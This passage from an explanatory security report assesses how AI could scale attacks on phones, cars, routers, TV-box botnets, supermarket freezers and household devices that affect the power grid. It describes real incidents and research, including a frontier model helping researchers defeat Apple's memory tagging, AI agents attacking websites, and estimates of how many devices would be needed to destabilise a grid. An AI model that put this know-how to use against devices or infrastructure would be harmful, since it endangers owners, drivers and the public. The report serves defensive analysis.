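| Android phone with Chrome 139 to 145, except 143 | Flaws in Chrome and a Qualcomm chip driver | Chrome data and saved WiFi passwords |

The two iPhone chains show how layers of defence limit what attackers can take. The chain of two flaws gave them cookies, while the chain of five gave them almost everything on the phone. Even the shorter chain could be very useful to a spy, because a stolen cookie can give access to its owner's email account.

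None of the three chains gave the attackers lasting access. They copied what they could and left, much as the suspected Russian group had done with DarkSword months earlier. That makes victims hard to count. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers had compromised (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*).

Sekoia couldn't tell whether the attackers wanted particular visitors or as many phones as possible. The military websites suggest they wanted particular visitors. Yet Helme, who runs a service that monitors scripts on websites, found 33 sites that had loaded the attackers' code during the Plerdy week, including those of a supermarket chain, a postal company and a small hotel. Helme thinks the attackers wanted both. A spy agency loses little by targeting many phones if it can sort through the stolen data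 later, which AI models already do for GTG-20006.

Publishing the details didn't immediately stop the attacks. Helme's records show the attackers' code on the chemical association's website on September 2 and still there on November 5, the day after Sekoia's report. The server that delivered the exploits was also still online.

Apple had patched the last of the flaws DarkSword used about six months before the attackers hijacked Plerdy's script, so they could compromise only iPhones that were months behind on updates. If an AI model let the same group build an exploit chain within days of each patch, the hijacked script would work on many more phones. This is probably the most direct way AI could turn such a campaign into a mass attack.

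### Why Android is different

Apple makes the iPhone's hardware and operating system and sends updates directly to every supported model. If an iPhone lacks an update, usually its owner hasn't installed it or the phone is too old to receive it.

An Android update often has to pass through several companies. Google fixes the code that all Android phones share. Companies such as Qualcomm fix their drivers, the software that lets the operating system control the phone's chips. The manufacturer then adapts these fixes to each of its models and sends them out. Some manufacturers do this within weeks and support a phone for seven years. Others take months, and many stop supporting their cheaper models after a few years, so an owner who installs every available update can still have a phone with known flaws.

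Many phone manufacturers buy the same chips, so a single flaw in a Qualcomm driver can affect phones from dozens of brands. Drivers are also valuable targets because they often run with the kernel's full privileges. In the case Sekoia reported, the driver flaw probably let the attackers read saved WiFi passwords, which an ordinary browser can't do.

Android's variety also makes attacks harder. Manufacturers change the kernel, so an exploit that depends on the exact layout of memory on one phone may fail on another. Even within Chrome, the attackers skipped version 143 but attacked the versions before and after it, for reasons Sekoia couldn't determine. An AI model that can quickly adapt and test exploits could weaken this protection, since much of the work is repeating the same task for each type of phone.

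Chrome is an exception to the slow updates. Google updates it through the Play Store, even on many phones that manufacturers no longer support. A phone with an outdated system but a current version of Chrome would have been safe from the Android exploit chain that Sekoia found. Its kernel would still be vulnerable to an attacker who got in another way, such as through a malicious app.

### How many phones lack current patches

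The best figures for iPhones are still iVerify's 14.2% and Apple's 24% on iOS 18, both from March 2026. Apple's figure includes some patched phones. Both have probably fallen since as people updated or replaced their phones. But MoldyRoost's operators were still paying for advertisements to deliver DarkSword and Coruna in November, so they were presumably finding enough old phones to make a profit.

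There seems to be no good current figure for how many Android phones lack recent security patches. Statistics on Android versions can't supply one, because two phones with the same version may have received their last security patches a year apart. Some manufacturers also keep patching older versions. A proper count would need the date of each phone's last security patch and would have to separate owners who ignored an update from those who never received one.

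No single percentage can show how many phones are exposed for lack of a patch, because the number depends on how quickly an attacker can turn the patch into an exploit. Nearly every phone lacks the patch on the day it comes out, so an attacker who needs only a day can target almost all of them. An attacker who needs a year is left mostly with phones that will never get it.

### Apple's memory tags and the Calif test

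Updates can't protect a phone from flaws that its manufacturer doesn't know about, so Apple also tries to make entire types of flaw harder to exploit. Its newest defence of this kind, Memory Integrity Enforcement, arrived with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. Apple said it took about five years of work.

Memory tagging attaches a small hidden number, called a tag, to each piece of memory that a program receives. The address the program uses to reach that memory carries the same tag, and the processor compares the two at every access. If the program runs past the end of its piece into the next one, or uses a piece it has already given back, the tags should no longer match. The processor then stops the program before the error can do any harm.

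Attackers can try to guess the tag. Apple built on a standard from the chip designer Arm in which a tag has 16 possible values, so a blind guess works about one time in 16, and two independent guesses in a row work about one time in 256. A wrong guess normally crashes the program, which can expose the attack. Attackers would much rather find another flaw that reveals the tag, which lengthens the chain further.

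Memory tags don't protect against logic errors. They also need a new chip, so iPhones sold before September 2025 will never have them. DarkSword was not a test of this defence, because the iPhone 17 came with iOS 26 and could not run the iOS 18 versions that DarkSword attacks.

In 2026, the security research company Calif tested the protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which also has it. With help from Mythos Preview, its researchers built a working exploit in about five days.

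The exploit started from local access, meaning the attacker could already run code on the Mac. On a phone, this would correspond to the last part of a chain, after the attacker has got through the browser and the sandbox. Human expertise was still necessary, and Calif's researchers are unusually skilled at attacking Apple's products. Nobody knows how long the same people would have taken without the model, so the five days don't measure how much AI contributed.

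The result still matters for a state, which can hire people with expertise like that of Calif's team. A small team with a frontier model defeated one of the strongest defences in any consumer device in less than a week. The defence may work much better against people without that expertise, so at least for now it probably reduces the number of groups that can attack the newest iPhones.

### Lockdown Mode

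Apple offers a further defence, Lockdown Mode, for people who have reason to expect attacks, such as journalists, politicians and activists. It turns off features that attackers often exploit, including most types of message attachment and some web technologies. In March, Google recommended it to anyone who couldn't install the updates against DarkSword.

Calif has since shown what appear to be attacks on iPhones themselves. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) contains videos the company presented at a security conference in Paris on October 16, including one of a one-click attack through the messaging app Signal and another involving iMessage. On November 3 the company posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. The attack arrived in a specially prepared PDF sent by AirDrop, Apple's system for sharing files between nearby devices, and survived an update to iOS 27.2, according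 to Rechsteiner's *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* (2026).

*Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* reports that, as of November 8, Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. A video is weaker evidence than an exploit others can examine. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether Calif defeated the memory tags or found a logic error that avoided them, or how much of the work an AI model did.

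This attack would be hard to carry out on a large scale because it uses AirDrop, which requires the attacker to be near the phone. Its ability to survive an update is more worrying, because people normally expect an update to close the flaws an attacker used and replace any altered parts of the operating system. If other attackers can build exploits that survive updates, updating would still protect phones they hadn't compromised, but would no longer reliably clean the ones they had.

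## Vehicles

A hacked car could injure people directly, but few known attacks have reached the steering or brakes. Most let the attacker locate a car, unlock it or start its engine. How far an attack gets depends mainly on which computer the attacker reaches first and what separates it from the others.

### How a car is connected

A modern car contains between 20 and 100 small computers, called electronic control units. One handles the anti-lock brakes, and another measures the angle of the steering wheel. They exchange messages over internal networks, usually of a type called Controller Area Network (CAN). Every unit on a CAN network receives every message, and a basic message carries no proof of which unit sent it. An attacker who can send messages on the right network may therefore be able to control the brakes.

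Cars typically have two main links to the outside. The telematics unit has its own SIM card and uses the mobile network to contact the manufacturer's servers. The head unit, behind the dashboard screen, runs the radio, maps, Bluetooth and often Wi-Fi. In some cars, one device does both jobs.

When an owner unlocks a car with a phone app, the app sends the request to the manufacturer's servers. The servers check that the account belongs to the car's owner and pass the command to the car's telematics unit, which signals the lock controller to unlock the doors. Anyone who can get the servers to accept their account as the owner's can therefore unlock the car without hacking the car itself.

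Many manufacturers separate a car's internal networks with a gateway, a computer that controls which messages can pass between them. The gateway might let the head unit read the car's speed but block any message it sends to the brakes.

### One car at close range

In 2011, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues showed that hackers could break into a car through mechanics' tools, CD players, Bluetooth and the mobile network. The attacks in earlier research had required plugging into the car, and critics had objected that someone with that much access could just cut a cable.

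Several of these routes require an attacker or an infected object to be near the car. A state could use them against one official or dissident, but it would need an agent near every target. AI doesn't remove that limit, so close-range attacks are a poor way to compromise cars in large numbers.

### Many cars through one part

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how the two researchers took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. The Jeep's head unit was connected to both internal networks, and nothing isolated it from the steering or brakes. Its main processor couldn't send CAN messages, but a second chip could, so the researchers replaced that chip's software with their own version.

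At first they could reach the Jeep only over its WiFi, from about 32 metres away. They expected the mobile carrier, Sprint, to block traffic between its customers' devices, but it didn't. Any device on Sprint's network could contact the car from anywhere in the country.

The researchers could track the car and operate its locks and turn signals. To shut off the engine, disable the brakes or turn the steering wheel, they needed the diagnostic messages that mechanics use. Most units ignore these messages when the car is moving faster than 5 to 10 miles per hour, but the researchers still cut the Jeep's power on a highway in a demonstration for a *Wired* journalist.

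#### Counting the Jeeps

Valasek and Miller also tried to estimate how many cars had the flaw. In one scan of Sprint's network, they found 2,695 vehicles that seemed vulnerable and came across 21 of them twice. Biologists use a similar method to count animals: if a second sample contains few animals from the first, the population must be large. The formula is

N ≈ (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1) / (m − 2),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples and m is the number of animals in both. The researchers used 2,695 for both samples and 21 for m, which gave about 382,000 vehicles, or between 292,000 and 471,000 allowing for error.

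Fiat Chrysler, which made the Jeep, then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The researchers conceded that their estimate was low. This was probably because the scan could find only cars that were connected at the time, so cars in regular use were more likely to turn up twice. The estimate was therefore closer to a count of reachable cars than of the vulnerable cars that the recall covered. The researchers compromised only their own test vehicle, but they warned that a program could have spread from car to car by itself.

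The number was so large because many models used the same part. According to the US regulator's summary in *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, the recalled vehicles all had head units from one supplier, Harman. The scan found Dodges, Rams and Chryslers as well as Jeeps.

#### Two fixes at different speeds

On July 24, 2015, Sprint blocked the traffic that the attack relied on, which immediately protected all the cars from long-distance attacks. Repairing the cars took much longer, because owners had to install the patch from a USB drive or visit a dealer. *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, shows that about 38% of the vehicles had been repaired by late October. A year after the recall, 80% had been repaired, which left roughly 280,000 unrepaired.

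### A whole fleet through the manufacturer's servers

In June 2024, the security researcher Sam Curry and colleagues found that they could register as dealers on a website meant for real Kia dealers. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that this let them add themselves to the account of a car they had never touched. They needed only its licence plate and about 30 seconds, and the owner received no notification.

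Curry's claim that this worked on almost any Kia made after 2013 is slightly overstated, because his own table includes many versions from 2018 to 2020 on which none of the functions worked. On most newer models, an attacker could have located the car, unlocked it, started or stopped it, and sounded the horn. On some, the attacker could also have accessed a camera. Kia told Curry in August that it had fixed the flaw, and said that nobody had exploited it maliciously.

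Curry's *Hacking Subaru* describes a similar discovery that November. A website for Subaru employees let an outsider reset an employee's password, which gave access to customer accounts and connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. An attacker could have unlocked and started cars, and downloaded a year of each car's movements, accurate to within five metres. The record for Curry's mother's car contained 1,600 locations. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day, and Curry published the details in January 2025.

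A spy agency would probably find the location records more useful than the ability to open car doors. The records could show where an official sleeps, whom the official visits and when the car is usually empty. The agency could also search by name, without first finding out which car the official drives.

Sending commands to many cars at once could cause a different kind of harm. In earlier work on about a dozen car companies, Curry and other researchers found flaws that would have let attackers locate, unlock or start an estimated 15.5 million vehicles, or disable their starters. Disabling a million starters overnight would cause enormous disruption but probably no crashes. Nobody has shown that these companies' servers would have passed on that many commands before someone noticed.

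The cases gave attackers very different powers:

| Case | Track | Unlock | Engine or power | Steering and brakes | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeep, 2015 | Yes | Yes | Could shut off | Mostly at low speed | 1.4 million recalled |
| Kia, 2024 | Yes | Most newer models | Remote start and stop on most newer models | No | No published count |
| Subaru, 2024 | Yes, with a year of history | Yes | Remote start and stop | No | Connected cars in three countries |

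Remote stop normally turns off only an engine that someone started remotely, and Curry doesn't describe stopping a car in motion. The servers accept a short list of commands that doesn't include steering.

The manufacturer's update system can do more, because it replaces the car's software. In October 2025, some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids lost power on the road after installing a faulty update from the manufacturer. This was an accident, but it shows that an update can affect a moving car. To install a malicious update, an attacker would usually also have to break into the system that approves updates, because cars are supposed to reject any update without the manufacturer's digital signature.

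### Where AI would help

The Kia and Subaru flaws were ordinary mistakes in websites, and Curry thought the Subaru techniques would be familiar to most security researchers. AI agents already attack websites, as exploit_agent did, so they are more likely to help with attacks through a manufacturer's website than with attacks that start inside the car. But an attacker can't copy a manufacturer's servers and test exploits on them in private, so the agent would have to probe the real ones, where the manufacturer might notice. The attacker needs only one car of the right make to check that an attack works.

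Controlling the car itself takes more work. Valasek and Miller had earlier spent a year working out which messages controlled a Ford and a Toyota, but their findings didn't fully carry over to the Jeep. When they sent it false braking messages, its brake computer detected the conflict with the real ones and turned off collision prevention. A model good at reverse engineering could shorten this work, but the operator would still need a car or an expensive test rig for each design.

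Several features of the car industry help attackers. Manufacturers reuse old code, and a part from one supplier can carry the same flaw into several brands. Cars also last much longer than phones. The average car on American roads is more than 12 years old, and many older ones can't receive updates over the air, so a flaw that an AI model finds in an old head unit could remain unpatched for years.

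### When the state has influence over the manufacturer

Manufacturers have a legitimate connection to their vehicles. A state that can give orders to a manufacturer could make it misuse that connection, without needing to find a security flaw.

The Norwegian public transport operator Ruter tested this risk on two electric buses, a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. It tested them inside a mountain, where they had no outside connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls through a Romanian SIM card, and could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras weren't connected to the internet, and the VDL bus couldn't receive updates over the air.

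About 850 Yutong buses operate in Norway, according to EVMagz. Yutong responded that it stores the data in Germany, encrypts it and uses it only to maintain and improve the vehicles (Fortune, 2025). This response addresses concerns about spying better than concerns about remote control.

Some accounts of the test overstated its results. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "at will", but Ruter described only a theoretical possibility and reported no attempt to disable them. *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*, from the German transport magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, objects that Ruter should have compared the Yutong with a modern European bus, which would probably have had some online access too. The objection is fair, because the test can't show that Chinese buses are technically more exposed than European ones. It does show what a government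 could do if it controlled the manufacturer.

Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong and other companies use. The provider has since fixed them, but until then hackers with no influence over Yutong might also have been able to gain access.

Ruter found that the bus is fairly simple to defend because its important systems have only one connection to the outside world. The operator can cut that connection, or delay incoming updates and inspect them first. Ruter warns that this will get harder as buses gain more driver assistance and their systems become more closely connected. China is moving towards more remote access. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that new cars with driver assistance there will have to support remote management and continuous safety monitoring.

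### The American rule

The United States has chosen to keep such vehicles out. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on connected vehicles linked to China or Russia. BIS argues that those governments may force companies to share data or allow remote access. The rule covers the systems that let a car communicate with the outside and the software that lets it drive itself. It takes effect in stages:

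| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| March 17, 2025 | The rule takes effect |
| March 17, 2026 | Cut-off date for exempting older software |
| Model year 2027 | Bans on covered software and on sales by manufacturers with Chinese or Russian links |
| Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year | Ban on covered communications hardware |

The software ban now affects new cars. Polestar, a Swedish brand under Chinese control, can't sell new cars in the United States from model year 2027 (Brown, *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule*, 2026). Ford has asked for permission to keep importing its China-built Lincoln Nautilus (AsiaOne, *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses*, 2026).

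The rule has several gaps. It doesn't apply to vehicles already on the road or to those weighing 10,001 pounds or more, so it wouldn't cover a full-size bus like the one Ruter tested. When the department issued the rule, it said it planned a separate one for trucks and buses, The Record reported. *Navigating New BIS Regulations*, by the American law firm Honigman, explains that software written before the March 2026 cut-off is exempt if no company with Chinese or Russian links has changed it since. The exemption spares manufacturers from rewriting all their software, but it also lets them keep using the older code in new cars.

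The rule also does little to prevent hacking by outsiders. The Jeep, Kia and Subaru flaws did not involve Chinese or Russian suppliers, and a hostile state could exploit similar mistakes in any brand.

Congress may soon pass a stricter bill. Sponsors from both parties and both chambers announced an agreement on it on December 3, 2026, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026). It would add Iran and North Korea to the countries covered. *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries* (Vimal, 2026) notes that it would also ban resale. *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the vehicle ban would start on January 1, 2027, and that the hardware restrictions would include some electronics in electric-car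 batteries. The House may vote on it in the week of December 7, but the bill still needs approval from both chambers and the president.

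## Routers, home devices and other connected equipment

Routers, security cameras and TV boxes are the easiest connected devices to take over in large numbers. They are small computers, usually running Linux or Android, that lack most of a phone's protections.

### Why they are easy to take in bulk

Many devices ship with the same password on every unit of a model. The password is in the manual, and many owners never change it, so an attacker can use it to log in.

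Where that fails, attackers can often exploit flaws in old shared code. As with phone chips and car parts, one supplier's flaw can end up in many brands' products. A company that sells cameras may buy the chip and most of the software and add little more than its own name, so it may not know that it uses the faulty code.

These devices are also easy to reach. Phones rarely accept connections from unknown computers, but routers have to connect directly to the internet, and owners often expose cameras and video recorders to it so that they can watch from elsewhere. IPv4, the older internet addressing system still in wide use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses, and one computer with a fast connection can try them all in under an hour. An attacker can therefore reach nearly all vulnerable devices that are directly exposed to the internet, which is rarely possible with phones.

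Many of these devices never install updates automatically, and makers of cheap ones may stop releasing updates soon after the sale. An infected camera still shows a picture, so its owner has no reason to suspect anything.

### How a botnet grows

A botnet is a large set of compromised devices that one operator controls. The best-studied example is Mirai, which spread in the autumn of 2016. Its creators published the code. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Manos Antonakakis, Tim April and colleagues, reconstructs the botnet's growth.

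Each device infected with Mirai contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted remote logins. When it found one, it tried usernames and passwords from a list of 62 pairs, mostly factory defaults. If a pair worked, it sent the details to a server, and the operators' software then logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device reported to a control server and waited for orders. Because every infected device joined the search, Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours. It peaked at about 600,000.

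Mirai deleted its own file and ran only in the device's memory to avoid detection. Restarting the device removed it, but the device could be reinfected within minutes if its password hadn't been changed.

Mirai's operators used it for flooding attacks, in which thousands of devices send traffic to one target until it can't cope. On October 21, 2016, someone used Mirai to flood Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, which made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for hours. Three young Americans wrote Mirai. They had started out partly by attacking rival hosts of Minecraft video game servers.

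Some later botnets began using infected devices even faster. Bitsight's *RapperBot* describes one that used a device in a flooding attack within a split second of infecting it.

### Devices infected before their owners open the box

An attacker doesn't have to search for devices that arrive already infected. Claremont Graduate University (2025) lists three ways that malware got onto the cheap Android devices in the BADBOX 2.0 botnet. Some had it when they left the factory, some downloaded it from a control server when the owner first switched them on, and others got it when the owner installed an infected app from an unofficial store.

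In November 2026, Google and its partners took down XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes. According to *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026), Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had installed the malware on the boxes itself and sold criminals access to its customers' devices. Google tests Android products before approving them, but Videostrong got around the tests by loading the malware just after a device was first started. The same malware was in karaoke machines and telehealth devices.

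Much of the money came from residential proxies, services that let customers route internet traffic through someone else's home connection. Kimwolf, another botnet of TV boxes, spread quickly through these services. A home router normally blocks outsiders from reaching the devices in the home. But many proxy services let customers send traffic into the home network as well as out to the internet, so Kimwolf's operators could use one TV box to reach other devices in the same home. Krebs reports that they infected millions of boxes almost overnight. After Synthient, a company that tracks proxy services, published its research in January 2026, dozens of the services fixed the flaw and Kimwolf broke up into smaller botnets.

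| Botnet | Main devices | Published count | Main way in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mirai, 2016 | Cameras, video recorders, routers | About 600,000 at its peak | Default passwords |
| Raptor Train, 2020 to 2024 | Routers, cameras, storage devices | Over 260,000 in June 2024 | Flaws, both known and new |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | TV boxes, tablets, projectors | Over 10 million | Infection before or soon after sale |
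| Kimwolf, 2025 to 2026 | TV boxes | Over 2 million | Proxy services |
| XCPE, 2026 | TV boxes | Over 1.3 million | The manufacturer |

These figures are not fully comparable. The BADBOX 2.0 count comes from a lawsuit that Google filed in July 2025. Four months earlier, HUMAN Security, the company that exposed the botnet, had counted just over a million devices. The Raptor Train figure comes from the FBI and its partners. Lumen, the network company that discovered that botnet, estimated that only about 60,000 devices were active at its peak in June 2023. A device can also appear in more than one row, since several groups may have malware on the same TV box.

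XCPE may have been part of a much larger set of compromised devices. Google estimates that the takedown will also cut criminals off from more than 10 million other compromised devices, because Videostrong's customers had other ways of spreading their malware. The 10 million figure is an estimate of the takedown's effect, so it shouldn't be added to XCPE's own count or confused with the similar figure for BADBOX 2.0.

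### What states use them for

States mainly use home devices to hide where their spying comes from. A company in Chicago might notice a login from Beijing, but a login from a home router in Chicago looks like an employee's. The Raptor Train botnet hid Chinese hackers this way, and the FBI says a Beijing company, Integrity Technology Group, ran it. Lumen traced the operation back four years and blocked traffic to its known control servers. A device typically stayed in the botnet for only about 17 days, but replacements were easy to find.

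A takedown may not last. In December 2023, the FBI removed KV-botnet from infected routers. Chinese hackers had used the botnet to spy on American critical infrastructure. Lumen's *KV-botnet* describes a burst of new break-ins at about the same time, apparently an attempt by the operators to rebuild the network.

A state can also hide its hacking by renting access to a network of other people's devices. Google found that both espionage groups and criminals were using IPIDEA, a proxy network of millions of consumer devices, according to iTnews' *Google busts giant IPIDEA residential proxy network*. A state can also take over devices that criminals have already hacked. Criminals used default passwords to install malware on hundreds of routers, and Russian military intelligence then added its own tools and used the routers for spying. The FBI cleaned the routers in early 2024.

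Defenders can find such networks, but it takes patience. Telekom Security's *From Infected Zyxel to Exposed C2* (2026) describes how investigators traced a few suspicious logins to a compromised Zyxel device, examined it with the customer's permission, and from there found the operator's working files.

Flooding attacks are cruder. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for such attacks on Ukrainian banks in February 2022, days before the invasion. These attacks do little lasting damage, but they can cut people off from banking or news at a bad moment.

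A compromised device can also be useful because of where it is. A router handles the traffic of every phone and laptop in the home, which can include an official's work computer. Cameras show who comes and goes. Anthropic found that the suspected Russian group GTG-20006 had exploited flaws in camera-streaming services to watch live video from victims' cameras. As with the Kia and Subaru websites, the flaws were in the services, so the group did not need to find one in each camera.

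### The attacks on freezers

On the night of October 11, 2026, attackers changed the refrigeration settings at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets. At one shop near Bordeaux, they lengthened the defrost cycle to eight hours, and the temperature rose to about 50°C. French authorities say the attacks destroyed large amounts of food and caused at least 15 fires (Martin, 2026, *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*).

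A second wave on the night of November 1 affected businesses in at least 11 countries. Martin's *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (2026) counts more than 50 shops in Belgium alone. The attackers also tampered with cold storage at three sites of the French national blood service. Some units that normally ran at about −30°C were reset to 110°C, according to press reports cited in James's *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit* (2026). Martin's *French blood service hit by Europe-wide cyberattacks on refrigeration* (2026) reports that alarms went off and staff saved everything. The service says it was not the direct target and that the attackers came in through a refrigeration contractor.

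DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) concludes that the refrigeration controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords and settings. The attackers logged in and gave ordinary commands, so they needed no malware. Many of the controllers were also old, and Danfoss, one of the manufacturers, said that most of the affected products no longer received updates (Chan, Burrows and Hadjicostis, *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know*, 2026). There is no clear evidence that the attackers used AI, and they wouldn't have needed it.

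#### Who did it

On November 9, France blamed the October attacks on Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards that the United States had already linked to attacks on water utilities. French investigators cite Farsi text, along with tools and servers also used to scout other industrial equipment. Paris prosecutors have asked for international arrest warrants. Iran, which routinely denies such accusations, had not responded by that evening.

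The French report doesn't cover the November attacks, which remain unattributed. Two pro-Russian groups claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks in a video, but DomainTools Investigations notes that every detail in it was already public. Romania's cybersecurity chief doesn't suspect a state. The method was easy enough that someone else could have copied it after reading about the October attacks.

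The evidence that freezers on American military bases were hacked is weaker still. In late August, freezers failed within days of each other at shops on at least six bases, and at one of them someone seems to have changed the controls overnight. Satter, Vicens and Stewart (2026) report in *Pentagon treating military base freezer malfunctions as suspected cyberattack, officials say* that the Pentagon is treating the failures as a suspected hack. Officials suspect hackers linked to Iran, according to *Officials suspect Iran in series of cyberattacks on military base freezers* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But as of October 29, officials had not publicly established what caused the failures or whether they were sabotage, according to *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026).

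#### What this means for homes

The head of the EU's cybersecurity agency has warned that household appliances could be hacked next, according to Euronews' *ENISA-Chef warnt nach Kühlschrank-Hacks* (2026). Many have the same weaknesses as the shop freezers, such as default passwords and software that nobody updates.

Most household appliances are harder to reach, though. A connected fridge usually sits behind a home router and contacts its manufacturer's servers, so a stranger can't log in to it directly from the internet. An attacker would have to compromise those servers or first get into another device in the home, as Kimwolf's operators did. Spoiling the food in a home fridge also does less harm than spoiling a supermarket's stock. Attacks on equipment that uses or produces a lot of electricity could do much more damage.

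### Chargers, solar panels and heaters

An electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. In Europe, the generators turn in step at a rate that gives a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). If demand suddenly exceeds supply, they slow down and the frequency falls. The initial rate of the fall is roughly

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the sudden shortfall in power and S is the total capacity of the running generators. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full output.

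If 3 gigawatts of demand appear at once on a grid with 300 gigawatts of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 5 seconds, the frequency starts to fall by 0.05 Hz per second, which leaves time for reserve power to respond. On a grid a tenth of that size, the same demand makes the frequency fall ten times as fast. In continental Europe, automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 49 Hz to save the rest of the grid.

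Operators in continental Europe keep enough reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. A typical home car charger draws about 7 kilowatts, so switching roughly 430,000 of them at the same moment would change the load by about that much. But switching a charger has an effect only if a car is plugged in and able to charge. If one in ten chargers met that condition, the attacker would need to control more than 4 million.

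#### What the simulations found

Simulations give different estimates of how much damage such an attack could do. *BlackIoT* (2018), by Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor, simulated the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008. Raising demand by 1% overloaded some power lines. As those lines shut down, their load moved to others, which failed in turn until 86% of demand had lost power. The attacker would have needed to control about 210,000 air conditioners of 1 kilowatt each.

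Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick questioned this in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They modelled a large North American grid and included more of the protective equipment that real grids have. Attacks could still split the grid or force operators to disconnect some customers, but the grid survived a wide range of them without a general blackout. Modelling the protections in more detail makes this result more convincing, although it may not apply to smaller or more heavily loaded grids.

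An attacker could also switch devices on and off repeatedly, timed to work against the grid's own corrections. *Grid Shock* (2017), by Adrian Dabrowski, Johanna Ullrich and Edgar Weippl, estimated that 2.5 to 9.8 million infected devices would be enough to do this in continental Europe, even if they were only ordinary computers and printers. Botnets have reached that size, but a TV box uses very little power, and the attacker would have to control millions of boxes within a single grid.

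All three studies assume that the attacker already controls the devices and can switch them almost simultaneously. No publicly known attack has disturbed a grid through household equipment.

#### One company, many homes

The quickest way to control that many devices is probably through the companies that manage them. If the ShinyHunters affiliates did control home car chargers, as they claimed, that would be an example. Anthropic doesn't say how many chargers were involved or confirm that the criminals changed any settings. The effect on the grid would depend on how many cars were charging at the time.

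Solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels into the kind that homes use, may be a greater risk. Many connect to their manufacturer's servers, and on a sunny day they supply a large part of some countries' electricity. A 2025 study by the consultancy DNV for SolarPower Europe, an industry group, found that more than a dozen manufacturers each had well over 3 gigawatts of inverters installed in Europe. Switching off one of these manufacturers' inverters at noon could therefore use up the continent's power reserves. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in some American homes, apparently because of a dispute over who could sell them there.

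Electric water heaters and heat pumps typically draw a few kilowatts each. They store heat, so a household might not notice for hours that someone had switched them off. This makes them convenient for attackers as well as for energy companies that want to shift demand to off-peak hours.

### Why obscurity protects less

Criminals built the largest botnets without AI, and default passwords will probably remain the easiest way in for some time. AI matters more for devices that attackers used to ignore. Finding a flaw in a heater controller requires extracting its firmware and working out what the code does, which could take a specialist weeks. If, for illustration, that work cost $20,000 and only 5,000 homes had the controller, the attacker would spend $4 per home. If a model did the same work for $200, the attacker would spend 4 cents per home. Rare devices have been fairly safe because the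 cost of finding a flaw is spread over few targets, but AI may lower that cost enough to make them worth attacking.

Anthropic argues that obscurity no longer protects anything connected to the internet, because models make unusual systems easy to understand. The company bases this claim on criminals who broke into business software, which is weaker evidence about household firmware. GTG-10007's work on network appliances is more relevant, though models are still worse at reverse engineering than at reading source code.

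AI could also help attackers after they break into a device. Someone who has never seen a refrigeration controller or a solar inverter doesn't know which settings cause damage, but a model can explain them from the manual.

AI could matter most for attacks on the power grid. Chargers, inverters and heaters come from many manufacturers, and an attacker who understands only one brand may not control enough power to disrupt the grid. A small team using an AI model to analyse each brand's devices and servers could take control of devices from several brands at once.

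## How many devices could be compromised at once

Hundreds of millions of devices can share a flaw, but an attacker still has to get an exploit to each of them. The attacker can wait for people to open a web page, write code that spreads from device to device, or take over a system that already controls many devices. Past attacks show what limits each method.

### Websites and advertisements

An attack through a website can compromise only the phones that visit it, and the number of visits overstates the number of phones because people come back. If the same 100,000 people open a site every day for a month, the site records 3 million visits, but the attacker can compromise at most 100,000 phones. Many of those phones won't be vulnerable. DarkSword, for example, worked on about one iPhone in seven.

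Attackers can reach more people by hijacking something that many sites share, as APT29 did with Plerdy's tracking script, or by buying advertisements. Both methods depend on another company, which can remove the script or reject the advertisements once it notices the attack. A larger audience also makes discovery more likely, because each extra phone might crash or produce strange traffic that someone investigates. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for months therefore has a reason to keep the audience small.

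### Self-spreading code

A worm is a program that copies itself from one device to another without anyone opening anything. On May 12, 2017, a worm called WannaCry spread through Windows computers, encrypted their files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British review.

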